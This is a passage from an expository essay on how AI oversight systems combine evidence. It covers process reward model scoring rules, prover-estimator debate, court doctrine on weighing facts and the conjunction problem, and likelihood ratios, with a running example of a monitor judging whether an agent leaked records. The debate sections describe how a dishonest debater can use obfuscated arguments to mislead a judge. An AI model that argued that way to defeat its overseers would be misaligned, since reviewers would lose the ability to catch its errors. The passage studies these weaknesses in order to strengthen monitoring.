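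The last three rows fit the recommendation, since the product and the minimum both beat last-step scoring. But of the four models trained only on Monte Carlo labels, only the first did best with last-step scoring. When a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, the product beat last-step scoring for all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The argument about what the scores mean is convincing, but these results only weakly support last-step scoring in practice. Choosing the most common of the eight answers, without any reward model, was right 66.2 per cent of the time, more often than any of the first five reward models under any of the three rules.

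The rules for combining step scores may differ less than expected because some reward models have learned to base their scores mainly on the final answer. Four of the models Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, gave the final step the lowest score in over 40 per cent of solutions. In those solutions, taking the minimum score gives the same result as taking the last step's score.

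These tests also check only the final answer, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained three reward models on different labels and tested how well each chose answers and found the first wrong step. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels chose answers best, scoring 65.9 per cent, against 65.3 for a judge's labels and 64.9 for human ones. The order was reversed for finding errors, with F1 scores of 56.5 for human labels, 46.5 for the judge's and 40.1 for Monte Carlo. An oversight system that has to check how an agent reached a result should give more weight to the error-finding test.

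*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why Monte Carlo labels locate errors badly. A weak model may fail to finish a solution that is correct so far, which makes a sound step look wrong. A wrong step may also look sound because a strong model repairs the mistake later. When two models labelled solutions that people had already annotated, 52 per cent of one model's labels and 56 per cent of the other's were wrong.

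Ding and colleagues reduced these errors by adjusting each label for how often the labelling model solved the problem unaided and allowing for uncertainty about where the first error lay. Of two reward models trained on the adjusted labels, one scored 70.1 per cent with the minimum and 68.9 per cent with the last step, while the other scored 69.1 and 69.3 per cent. The adjustments may have made the scores a better measure of whether a step is correct, which would explain why the minimum worked well despite the Monte Carlo labels.

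Results outside mathematics also favour the minimum when steps are scored for correctness. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label steps in fourteen subjects, including law, history and biology. With the resulting reward model, using the minimum step score selected right answers more often than using the average or the last step's score. They did not compare the minimum with the product.

### Steps that rest on a doubtful premise

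A step can follow logically from a false premise, as when a model solving a geometry problem misreads a radius in the diagram but calculates correctly with it. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) try to separate such misreadings from errors in reasoning. The model solving the problem has to state which visual fact, if any, each step relies on. A second model, which does not see the solution, lists the facts it finds in the image. A program then compares the two lists and gives each stated fact a support score. The geometric mean of these scores is the solution's visual reliability, r.

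The system uses r to adjust, or "gate", the score of every step that relies on the image:

adjusted score = original score × 1/(1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))).

Scores run from −1 for a wrong step to 1 for a right one. A score of 0.8 falls to 0.76 if r is 0.8 and to 0.04 if r is 0.2. Steps that don't rely on the image keep their scores. A doubtful premise moves a score towards zero, meaning "no verdict", rather than towards −1. This distinguishes missing support from evidence of an error better than multiplication does, but the score of a step that the verifier had rightly rejected also moves towards zero.

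On a benchmark of human-checked steps, the full method reached an F1 of 67.5 per cent. Removing the list of facts lowered the score to 62.1, but shuffling the facts so that the relations between them were wrong lowered it more, to 59.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate lets one misread detail lower the scores of all the visual steps, including those that don't use it. They also acknowledge that the model solving the problem may fail to report that a step relies on the image.

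They scored each solution by rescaling its step scores to run from 0 to 1 and taking the geometric mean. Using this score to choose among eight attempts by a small vision model gave a right answer 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent for a single attempt. Scoring a solution by how far it got before its first error reached 41.3 per cent, scoring it by its share of correct steps reached 41.0, and giving later steps more weight did worst, at 39.5. The comparison left out the minimum, the plain product and the last step, so it shows only that the geometric mean was slightly better than four less common rules.

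### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Process reward models evaluate every step, which is impractical when an argument is very long or its steps are too hard for the monitor. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue about an answer and a judge examines only a small part of the dispute. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into sub-claims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and the first debater splits that one in turn, until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to settle.

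*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater claims a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step of the calculation, then to a library this step uses, and finally to which version is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

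Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that some step is wrong without being able to tell which. For example, suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way of finding them. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The opponent has to pick a range more or less at random, and the debater then splits that range in the same way. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

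Combining scores for the sub-claims doesn't reliably expose the flaw either. Suppose exactly one of a hundred sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which. A well-calibrated monitor gives each a truth score of 0.99, so the minimum and the average are both 0.99. The product is 0.37, but the chance that all hundred are true is zero, which is also the lower Fréchet bound. The product is too high because the errors are dependent. If 99 of the sub-claims are true, the last must be false.

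### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the original claim is true. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
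2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random according to these probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true. It then compares the result, 1 or 0, with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one. The estimator's reward is the reverse.
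5. The prover picks one sub-claim to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining sub-claim, and the protocol compares that verdict with the estimator's probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives the original claim a probability of 0 and gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false sub-claim. Every combination drawn from this distribution makes the original claim false, as the estimator predicted, so the prover gains nothing.

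Each sub-claim now has a probability of 0.9. If the prover pursues one and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, it would need information about the flaw's location that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect.

The protocol uses a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims, so it can represent any dependence between them. Separate probabilities would not be enough. If the estimator gave each of ten sub-claims 0.9 and the protocol treated them as independent, all ten would come out true in 35 per cent of draws, and the prover could exploit the mismatch with the original estimate of 0. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that each split produces only a few sub-claims.

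### The stability condition

An honest prover now has a harder task, because the estimator can raise a little doubt about many sub-claims at once. To protect honest provers, the theory requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the estimator's probability for each sub-claim, in any combination, can change the chance that the claim comes out true by at most ρ × ε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main proof fail. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake.

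Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An error of ε = ¼ for each favourable study can therefore reverse the verdict with certainty, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

An argument that needs every one of its steps is much less stable. If each of twenty steps has a 5 per cent chance of error and no two errors ever coincide, the argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 20. In version 1 of the records example, the case made up of A, B, C and the linking relation has a ρ of 4. Adding a network capture that would prove the leak by itself reduces ρ to 1, because the claim then fails only if the capture is wrong as well.

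The condition therefore excludes correct arguments that depend delicately on many sub-claims, such as long mathematical proofs. If a prover has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it because it can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the safe side. The prover needs only one stable argument to succeed. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical sub-claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for the less exact ones.

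Stability also determines how many debates training requires. In ordinary recursive debate with ten sub-claims per round and three rounds, an opponent who picks at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ³. That is 8 if ρ is 2, but 1,000 if ρ is 10, so most of the advantage disappears.

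### What the proof guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover that can answer every sub-claim with a stable argument receives at least a fixed reward on average, whatever the estimator does. Rewards grow from round to round so that an estimator that starts with false probabilities and later switches to true ones loses more at the switch than it had gained. The second part covers dishonest provers and doesn't require stability. For every prover, some estimator needing only moderately more computation can keep the prover's average reward close to the fixed reward multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. Honest answers therefore receive the highest average reward, but the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

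The theorem also assumes that right answers to the sub-claims always give the right answer to the claim. In version 2 of the records example, the argument "A, B and C are true, so the agent leaked the records" breaks this assumption. An estimator that correctly gave the claim a low probability and the three premises high probabilities would look inconsistent, and the prover would be rewarded for pointing this out. Someone still has to check that the sub-claims include the linking relation.

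The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training will find one. It constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers at every stage, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. They recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent adapted to its latest arguments.

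## How courts treat items of evidence and elements of a claim

Debate is modeled on the courtroom, where two sides argue before people who did not see the events and must combine what they hear. Courts distinguish items of evidence, which bear on one question, from elements, which must all hold for a claim to succeed. The rules for the two differ, and judges and scholars still argue about both.

### Weighing facts together

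The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A police officer may stop somebody briefly on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, which requires considerably less evidence than showing that a crime is more likely than not. An arrest requires stronger grounds, called probable cause. If the officer lacked sufficient grounds, a court can exclude the evidence found as a result.

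In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a stop in which a Border Patrol agent found more than 100 pounds of marijuana in a vehicle on an unpaved road in a remote part of Arizona. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* explains that an appeals court ruled against the stop after giving no weight to seven of the facts the agent had observed. The justices rejected this "divide-and-conquer analysis", writing that the appeals court seemed to think any observation with an innocent explanation counted for nothing (reprinted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2002).

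The case in the records example would fail under the appeals court's rule, because A, B and C each have an innocent explanation. The rule is even harsher than taking the maximum, which would still give a score of 0.05.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle to an arrest in *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018). Police in Washington had answered a complaint about a loud party in a house that neighbours described as vacant. They found hardly any furniture, a makeshift strip club in the living room, and guests who ran or hid. Many guests said they were at a bachelor party, but nobody could name the bachelor. Two women said the tenant, known as Peaches, had given them permission to be there. Peaches was not in the house. She gave several evasive answers by telephone, then admitted she had no right to use it. The police arrested all 21 people for unlawful entry.

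Sixteen of them sued. The lower courts found no evidence that the guests knew they were trespassing, and damages and legal fees came to nearly $1 million. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the appeals court had viewed each fact in isolation and dismissed any fact with an innocent explanation. The officers were entitled to judge such explanations against everything else they knew. A recent move might explain the bare rooms, for example, but the house contained no boxes or moving supplies. Context can also weaken evidence of innocence. Working electricity suggests a tenant, but an owner could have kept paying the bills while looking for one.

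### Four facts about a parked car

The dispute over method became sharper in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided that April without hearing oral argument. On a winter night in 2023, a police officer in Washington knew four things:

1. A dispatcher had reported a suspicious vehicle at a particular address.
2. Two people ran from a parked car there as soon as the police car pulled in.
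3. It was almost 2 a.m.
4. The driver, a fifteen-year-old known in the case as R.W., then began to reverse out of the parking space with a rear door still open.

The officer blocked the car, drew a gun and told R.W. to put his hands up. Somebody had reported the car stolen, but this could not justify the stop because the officer learned of the report only afterwards.

In *In re R.W.* (2025), Judge Shanker of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals had ruled for R.W. The court first assessed the legitimacy and weight of each fact, then weighed the facts together. It excluded two facts at the first stage. The first was the dispatcher's report of a suspicious vehicle, because nobody had told the trial court why the dispatcher considered it suspicious. If unexplained reports counted, an officer with no grounds for a stop could create them by passing a hunch to a colleague. The second was the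 flight of the two passengers, which counted against R.W. only if other facts suggested that the three were associated in a suspicious manner. A passenger might run because of an outstanding warrant or a curfew, and R.W.'s only connection to the two who ran was having been in the same car. Only the late hour and the car's movement remained, and the court found these insufficient.

The suspicious association is a linking relation because without it, the flight is evidence only about the passengers. Shanker described such association as a spectrum, from a customer who happens to be in a bar when police arrive to search it to two people in identical masks who run into a bank with guns drawn.

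Both sides agreed that a court must consider all the circumstances, as the District of Columbia (2025) noted in a brief. They disagreed about whether a court could exclude some facts before doing so, and the Supreme Court ruled that it could not. The majority reasoned that most drivers whose passengers suddenly ran away would at least check the doors before driving off, so R.W.'s reversing suggested that he too had something to hide.

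On this reading, the reversing is evidence for the linking relation, and the flight makes the reversing look odd. Shanker had judged the association from R.W.'s presence in the car alone, and had judged the reversing without considering the flight. Shanker therefore assessed each fact without the one that gave it weight. A first screen based on support scores has the same flaw in the records example.

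Justice Jackson dissented. She wrote that any readable analysis has to "tick through factors", as the majority's own did, and that every court leaves out some facts, such as the colour of the passengers' clothing. She conceded that "excise" was a poor word for what the lower court did, but saw no error in its method. If the majority merely thought that the flight deserved some weight, she argued, that was a disagreement about one case.

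Jackson is right that a reviewer must take facts one at a time to explain a decision, and that giving a fact no weight is not in itself a mistake. But a reviewer can safely give a fact zero weight only after considering it alongside the others. The reviewer can disregard the clothing because it adds nothing to any combination of the other facts. The flight adds little to the suspicion against the driver by itself, but it adds a good deal once the car starts to move.

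The majority did not resolve a separate problem with the dispatch call. It listed the call among the facts that the lower court had wrongly removed, but did not answer Shanker's point that the call's basis was unknown. An oversight system faces this problem whenever one monitor passes an unexplained alert to another. If the alert is based on log entries that the second monitor also reads, treating the alert and the entries as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice. Requiring monitors to cite the entries behind every alert would avoid this.

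These cases are about whether to investigate or arrest, not whether somebody is guilty, so they don't support treating a joint score of 0.70 as a verdict. Considering all the facts together also leaves much to the individual judge. The trial judge and the Supreme Court majority thought the four facts justified the stop, while Shanker's court thought they did not.

### Strands in a cable and links in a chain

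In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), the English judge Chief Baron Pollock told a jury that circumstantial evidence, from which people infer a fact that no witness observed, is more like a rope than a chain. One cord of a rope may be too weak to hold the weight, but three together may be strong enough, whereas a chain falls if one link breaks.

Australian courts later had to decide what this meant for the criminal standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt". Hamer traces the argument in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction* (1997). In *Chamberlain* (1984), a case about the alleged murder of a baby, two High Court judges wrote that jurors could not base an inference of guilt on a fact unless they were satisfied of that fact beyond reasonable doubt. A majority concluded that the jury should not have relied on evidence of the baby's blood in the family car, because the defence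 had cast doubt on the tests. Applied generally, such a rule would exclude every item of evidence that did not meet the full standard on its own.

The High Court restated the law in *Shepherd* (1990), an appeal against a conviction for conspiring to import heroin. Two undercover officers testified that they had heard the accused taking instructions, several accomplices implicated him, and the prosecution attributed financial transactions to the operation. Justice Dawson held that the jury should consider all this evidence together and did not have to be sure of each part. Only a fact that is an indispensable link in the reasoning towards guilt may need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Queensland Courts' guidance for judges, *Circumstantial Evidence*, last reviewed in March 2025, keeps this distinction.

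Hamer reports a calculation by Justice Roden that illustrates the difference between needing only one of several facts and needing all of them. Suppose three facts are each 90 per cent likely. If any one of them is enough to prove guilt, the chance that at least one is true is 99.9 per cent. If proving guilt requires all three, the chance that all are true is just under 73 per cent, and requiring a fourth such fact reduces it to below 66 per cent.

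Roden's figure of 99.9 per cent depends on the assumption that each fact would suffice alone, so it does not apply to Pollock's rope, in which a single cord is too weak. For evidence of that kind, Hamer multiplies likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each piece favours guilt over innocence.

Roden's figures also assume that the facts are independent. In *Chamberlain*, Justice Deane imagined two hundred matters, any one of which would establish guilt, each proved only to the civil standard of more likely than not. He thought it absurd to make a jury disregard them all. If each is 51 per cent likely and they are independent, it is practically certain that at least one is true. But if all two hundred come from one witness, who is either truthful or lying throughout, the chance may still be only 51 per cent, and the cable metaphor doesn't distinguish between these cases.

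Premises that give joint support are easy to mistake for strands because each looks weak alone. In the records example they are more like links, since the joint score falls sharply if any one of them is missing. But if the log also contains a network capture that proves the leak by itself, none of them is needed. So whether a premise is a link or a strand depends on the rest of the case, and the removal test can show which it is.

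A case can fall short of the standard of proof even when each indispensable link meets it. Deane warned that a minimal doubt about each of four necessary matters is greatly magnified when they are combined. For example, if the standard is 95 per cent and four independent links each just meet it, the probability that all four are true is only about 81 per cent.

Another instruction in the Queensland guidance suits joint support well. In a circumstantial case, guilt must be the only rational inference from the circumstances, and jurors must acquit if any reasonable possibility of innocence remains. Without hashes, it is possible that the agent exported the records for a back-up and uploaded a price list. This account fits A, B and C, so the claim fails. Matching hashes would rule it out. A monitor that has to write down the best innocent account can therefore discover that it needs a linking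 relation missing from its checklist.

### The conjunction problem

A legal claim holds only if all its elements are true. In a US civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that each element is more likely than not. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) gives the example of negligence, which requires a breach of duty, causation and damages. If the three are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, every element meets the standard, but the probability of the whole claim is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

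This is a paradox only if the law lets a party win by proving each element and also requires the whole claim to be more likely than not. Neither condition follows from probability theory.

Judging elements separately also makes the verdict depend on how somebody divided the claim. A claim with a probability of 0.36 fails if a jury judges it as a single element, but passes if the jury judges it as two independent elements, each with a probability of 0.6. An oversight system that accepts a claim when every item on a checklist scores above 0.5 has the same weakness, because whoever writes the checklist can turn a rejection into an acceptance by splitting an item in two.

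### Judging the whole claim or the weakest element

Schwartz and Sober answer that proving each element is necessary but not sufficient. The jury must also find that the whole claim is more likely than not, so the plaintiff in the example loses. According to their survey, jury instructions in most US jurisdictions already fit this reading, although special verdict forms, which ask jurors about each element separately, make the position less clear. They cite legal scholar Richard Friedman's suggestion that checking elements separately is a helpful shortcut to a verdict against a claim. The upper Fréchet bound justifies the shortcut, since it implies that if one element's probability is below the threshold, the whole claim's is too.

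Some scholars think this would be unfair to plaintiffs. With three equally likely and independent elements, each would need a probability of about 0.79. Schwartz and Sober reply that the elements of a claim usually depend on one another, which makes the gap between the probability of each element and that of the whole claim much smaller. Suppose the breach has a probability of 0.6, causation has 0.95 given the breach, and damages have 0.95 given both. The whole claim then has a probability of 0.54 and succeeds, even if each element alone has a probability of only 0.6. The gap remains wide when the elements rest on unrelated evidence, but then the claim is likely to be false.

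Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, would let the plaintiff win. Clermont argues that jurors form beliefs, which measure how far the evidence has proved a fact, rather than probabilities. A belief of 0.4 in a fact does not imply a disbelief of 0.6, because a juror with little evidence can leave some belief uncommitted. The belief in two facts together equals the lower of the two separate beliefs, since the evidence has proved both facts only as far as it has proved the weaker one. Three elements at 0.6 therefore give a belief of 0.6 in the whole claim.

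Clermont also disagrees with Schwartz and Sober about what the law says. Clermont's earlier *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) treats it as indisputable that the law tells jurors to apply the standard element by element and not to multiply. Schwartz and Sober's survey supports only part of this. Jurors do have to consider each element, but in most places the instructions do not clearly require them to find for the plaintiff when every element meets the standard.

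Distinguishing thin evidence from evenly balanced evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that the minimum is a good guide to action. Somebody deciding whether to shut down an agent needs to know how often such verdicts are right, which is a question of probability. Clermont accepts that chances multiply, and calculates that ten independent propositions, each at 0.9, have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one that is wrong, but regards this as relevant to a bet and not to a belief. Clermont also concedes that in a book of a thousand propositions, the number is itself evidence of a mistake and could tip the balance against believing them all. It is hard to see why the number of propositions should matter at a thousand but not at ten.

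### Comparing rival accounts

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo propose a theory of relative plausibility, in which jurors compare the two sides' explanations of all the evidence instead of scoring each element. Jurors consider how coherent and simple each explanation is, how much of the evidence it covers and how well it fits what they already know. A side wins if its explanation is more plausible than the other's by enough to meet the standard of proof. Allen and Pardo see it as an advantage that nobody has to invent numbers.

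This approach can express joint support without special rules, because an explanation of all the evidence together has to include the relation that links the items. "The agent exported the records and sent that file to the firm" states the relation, while the rival account denies it. Once both accounts are stated, the obvious next step is to find evidence that fits only one of them, such as the hashes.

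The better of two explanations can still be improbable. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, describes a juror who thinks the plaintiff's explanation is 35 per cent likely, the defendant's is 25 per cent likely, and there is a 40 per cent chance that something else happened. If the juror chooses between only the two parties' explanations, the plaintiff wins even though the juror thinks the plaintiff's explanation is probably false.

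Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that relative plausibility and probability theory do not compete. In Lazic's view, the jury's task is to compare explanations, and probability theory provides a way to do it, just as a particular sorting procedure provides a way to sort a list of numbers. If judgments of plausibility meet basic consistency requirements, such as giving the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, a theorem by R. T. Cox implies that they follow the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds, which is the probability of one divided by the probability of the other, given the evidence. Lazic credits Aitken, Taroni and Bozza (2022) with making the same connection.

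Lazic claims that these odds remove the conjunction problem, but the calculation omits the cases where only one element is false, in which the plaintiff's claim also fails. If two independent elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is 0.49, just below one half. Lazic instead multiplies the odds of each element, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, and gets 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. That figure is the ratio of the probability that both elements are true, 0.49, to the probability that both are false, 0.09. Including the cases where only one is false lowers the odds to 0.49/0.51, or 0.96, so the plaintiff narrowly loses.

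The three elements at 0.6 show more fully how much depends on the choice of rival.

| Elements that hold | Number of combinations | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Exactly two | 3 | 0.144 | 0.432 |
| Exactly one | 3 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| None | 1 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The plaintiff's account is more probable than any other single combination. It is 1.5 times as probable as an account in which only one particular element fails, and 3.4 times as probable as the account in which no element holds. But the seven combinations in which at least one element fails are together 3.6 times as probable as the plaintiff's account.

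Edward Cheng proposed in 2012 that a plaintiff should win if their claim is more probable than each alternative taken separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), Urbaniak objected in 2019 that Cheng never compares the claim with its denial, which may be more probable than the claim. Cheng's comparison might be fair in a civil trial if the defendant has committed to one version of events. It is a poor rule for deciding whether an agent did something wrong, because the agent is innocent if any of the innocent accounts is true.

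Changing the comparison therefore does not remove the conjunction problem. For a question of fact, Schwartz and Sober's answer is the soundest of the four. It is compatible with comparing explanations, as long as the plaintiff's explanation has to outweigh all the alternatives combined.

### How lay people combine elements

Most of this debate concerns how jurors should reason. Irvine ran four online experiments on how people actually reason, using a dispute in which Bill buys a house from Steve, discovers a plumbing problem and sues him for fraud.

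In the first experiment, 766 people read either a strong or a weak version of Bill's case and judged either two or four elements. On average, participants put the chance that Bill had proved the case at 82 per cent in the strong version and 53 per cent in the weak one. The number of elements made no detectable difference, with averages of 66 per cent for two elements and 68 per cent for four. Irvine calculated that multiplication would have lowered the four-element figure by at least 3.8 points, and a statistical test ruled out a fall of that size.

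The second experiment varied the legal instructions. Some of the 93 participants read that they should find for Bill if every element was more likely true than not. The others read that Bill had to prove both the overall claim and each element, so they could find against him even if he proved every element. Bill won 57 per cent of the time with the first instruction and 54 per cent with the second. The sample was too small to exclude a modest effect, so the result is only weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

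The other two experiments tested the combination rule more directly. Irvine gave 251 people twelve versions of the case, each stating the probabilities of two elements, such as 60 and 70 per cent, and told them the elements were independent. Each person gave an overall probability and a verdict. Irvine found the rule that best matched each person's twelve answers, and classified the person as having no clear rule if that match was off by more than 10 points on average. In the last experiment, 399 people saw phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of percentages, and 124 of them had to turn the phrases into numbers before judging the whole case.

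| Closest rule | People given percentages | People who turned phrases into numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 139 (55%) | 75 (60%) |
| Product | 21 (8%) | 6 (5%) |
| Minimum | 20 (8%) | 16 (13%) |
| Maximum | 8 (3%) | 9 (7%) |
| One element only | 18 (7%) | 4 (3%) |
| No clear rule | 45 (18%) | 14 (11%) |

Averaging was by far the most common rule, and multiplication was rare even though Irvine had told participants that the elements were independent. A short introduction to probability helped a little. Twelve per cent of the people who saw it before judging the cases multiplied, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw it afterwards.

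Four of the twelve cases with percentages recreated the conjunction problem, because each element's probability was above one half but their product was below it. Of the participants, 68 per cent found for Bill in all four of these cases, and only 9 per cent found against him in all four. This fits the element-by-element reading of the law, but averaging the elements' probabilities also gives results that no reading supports. If one element is 90 per cent likely and the other 40, the average is 65, which favours Bill even though a necessary element is probably false. On average, participants' verdicts agreed with their own overall probability in 11.2 of the twelve cases, but agreed with the rule that both elements must pass in only 9.1.

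These participants worked alone on short summaries, without lawyers or other jurors, so real juries may do better. But a human reviewer who sees several scores from AI monitors is in much the same position and will probably average them, so the dashboard should display the probability of the whole claim, or its upper and lower bounds, next to the scores. Asking the reviewer to judge each element and then form an overall impression is not a reliable substitute.

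### What AI oversight can borrow from the courts

The most useful legal practice may be to set different standards for different decisions. US law requires more evidence for an arrest than for a brief stop, and more still for a conviction. An oversight system follows the same principle if it treats a joint score only as a reason to compare the files. Opening two files is far less intrusive than stopping a teenager at gunpoint, so a first inspection can require less evidence than a police stop, provided that false alarms do not overwhelm the reviewers.

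Courts can rely on somebody to present the other side. R.W.'s lawyers argued that a passenger might run for reasons that had nothing to do with the driver, and the defence in *Chamberlain* challenged the blood tests. An agent under review usually has no advocate. A lone monitor may settle on the first plausible explanation, as Qwen did when it accepted false combinations of facts in Liu and Zhao's tests. A designer can assign a second model to argue for the agent's innocence, but if that model argues poorly, a weak accusation will look strong. The final decision should therefore not depend only on which model gave the better account.

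A burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. If the upload log is lost, the claim that the agent leaked records fails, because the accuser has to prove it. If the agent must instead show that an upload is allowed before making it, missing evidence counts against the agent. Both rules give a verdict, but "not proved" could mean that the log was lost or that it cleared the agent, so the system must also record which one occurred. Clermont's uncommitted belief preserves this difference. Lazic suggests giving all the evidence less weight when something important is absent, such as the victim's body in a murder case, but admits that it may be hard to decide how much less.

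None of the legal approaches measures dependence for the reviewer. People who weigh all the circumstances or compare whole explanations can allow for dependence without supplying numbers, but only if they notice it. Schwartz and Sober's rule accounts for it exactly but requires a conditional probability for each element after the first. Posterior odds require a probability for every rival account. Clermont's minimum requires only one score per element, because Clermont applies it whether or not the elements depend on each other.

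Appeals are possible because judges give reasons. This is the practical point of Jackson's dissent. The Supreme Court could identify the disputed step in Shanker's reasoning only because Shanker had gone through the facts in order. A monitor that reads a whole log and returns only 0.70 gives a reviewer no reasoning to examine. It could give its joint score first and then explain what each entry contributed. Unlike a court, the system can check that explanation with the removal test.

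Courts also seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was right. Schwartz and Sober know of no empirical study suggesting that juries favour undeserving plaintiffs whose elements each pass but have probabilities that multiply to less than one half. The legal rules therefore rest mostly on argument and tradition. Designers of an oversight system can instead test their rules by planting cases whose answers they know, such as versions 1 and 2 of the records example, and counting the errors each rule makes.

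## Likelihood ratios and Bayesian networks

Cases with known answers can also show how often a sign of misuse appears in sessions with misuse and in sessions without it. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. It measures how strongly the sign supports the claim of misuse, and probability theory gives an exact rule for combining such ratios. Legal scholars dispute whether jurors should reason this way, but an oversight system handles thousands of similar sessions and can count them.

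### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H be the claim that a session contains misuse, and E the evidence. The chance that both are true can be worked out in two ways:

P(H and E) = P(H given E) × P(E) = P(E given H) × P(H).

The same equation holds for "not H". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H given E)/P(not H given E) = P(H)/P(not H) × P(E given H)/P(E given not H).

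The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent.

*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) illustrates the rule with two types of box. The first type contains only white balls, and the second contains one white ball and twelve black ones. A white ball is 13 times as probable from the first type, so if both types were equally likely beforehand, drawing a white ball makes the first type 93 per cent likely. If the second type was 13 times as likely beforehand, the same draw makes the two types equally likely.

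The likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence has to be calculated with the first piece as given. D'Agostini returns the first ball to the box and shakes it, so the first draw doesn't affect the second, and two white balls have a combined ratio of 13 × 13 = 169. But if the first ball stays out, a box that held only one white ball can't produce a second. Two white balls then prove that the box is of the first type, although each draw has a ratio of only 13 by itself.

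During the Second World War, the mathematician Alan Turing added the logarithms of likelihood ratios when breaking German naval codes, because adding is easier than multiplying. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing, later developed the idea under the name "weight of evidence". Turing's unit, the deciban, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 counts as 10 decibans and a ratio of 1 as zero. Weak support adds to strong support instead of diluting it as it would in an average, so a report with a ratio of only 1.2 still adds 0.8 decibans.

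### Three signs and three answers

Suppose the system checks each of the agent's sessions in the records example for three signs: an export of customer records, an upload to an outside server, and contact with a server whose owner may not hold such records. Each sign appears in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions and 80 per cent of misuse sessions, and the prior odds of misuse are 1 to 1,000. These rates are invented. One sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 8, so seeing it raises the chance of misuse from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent. The effect of seeing all three depends on how often they occur together.

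| How the signs occur | All three in ordinary sessions | All three in misuse sessions | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 51.2% | 512 | 34% |
| Always together, from one cause | 10% | 80% | 8 | 0.8% |
| Rarely together in ordinary sessions | 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 | 83% |

The second row might describe a scheduled job that produces all three signs whenever it runs, so the second and third signs add nothing to the first. In the third row, exports occur during back-ups and uploads during publishing, and ordinary sessions seldom involve both. The signs occur together in misuse sessions about as often as they would if they were independent, so nearly all the extra strength comes from how rarely they occur together in ordinary sessions.

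The individual rates barely constrain the joint ratio. By the Fréchet bounds, all three signs could occur together in 0 to 10 per cent of ordinary sessions and 40 to 80 per cent of misuse sessions, so the joint ratio could be anything from 4 upwards. Multiplying the separate ratios isn't a cautious default, because the result, 512, is far too high in the second row and far too low in the third. Somebody has to estimate the ratio for the three signs together.

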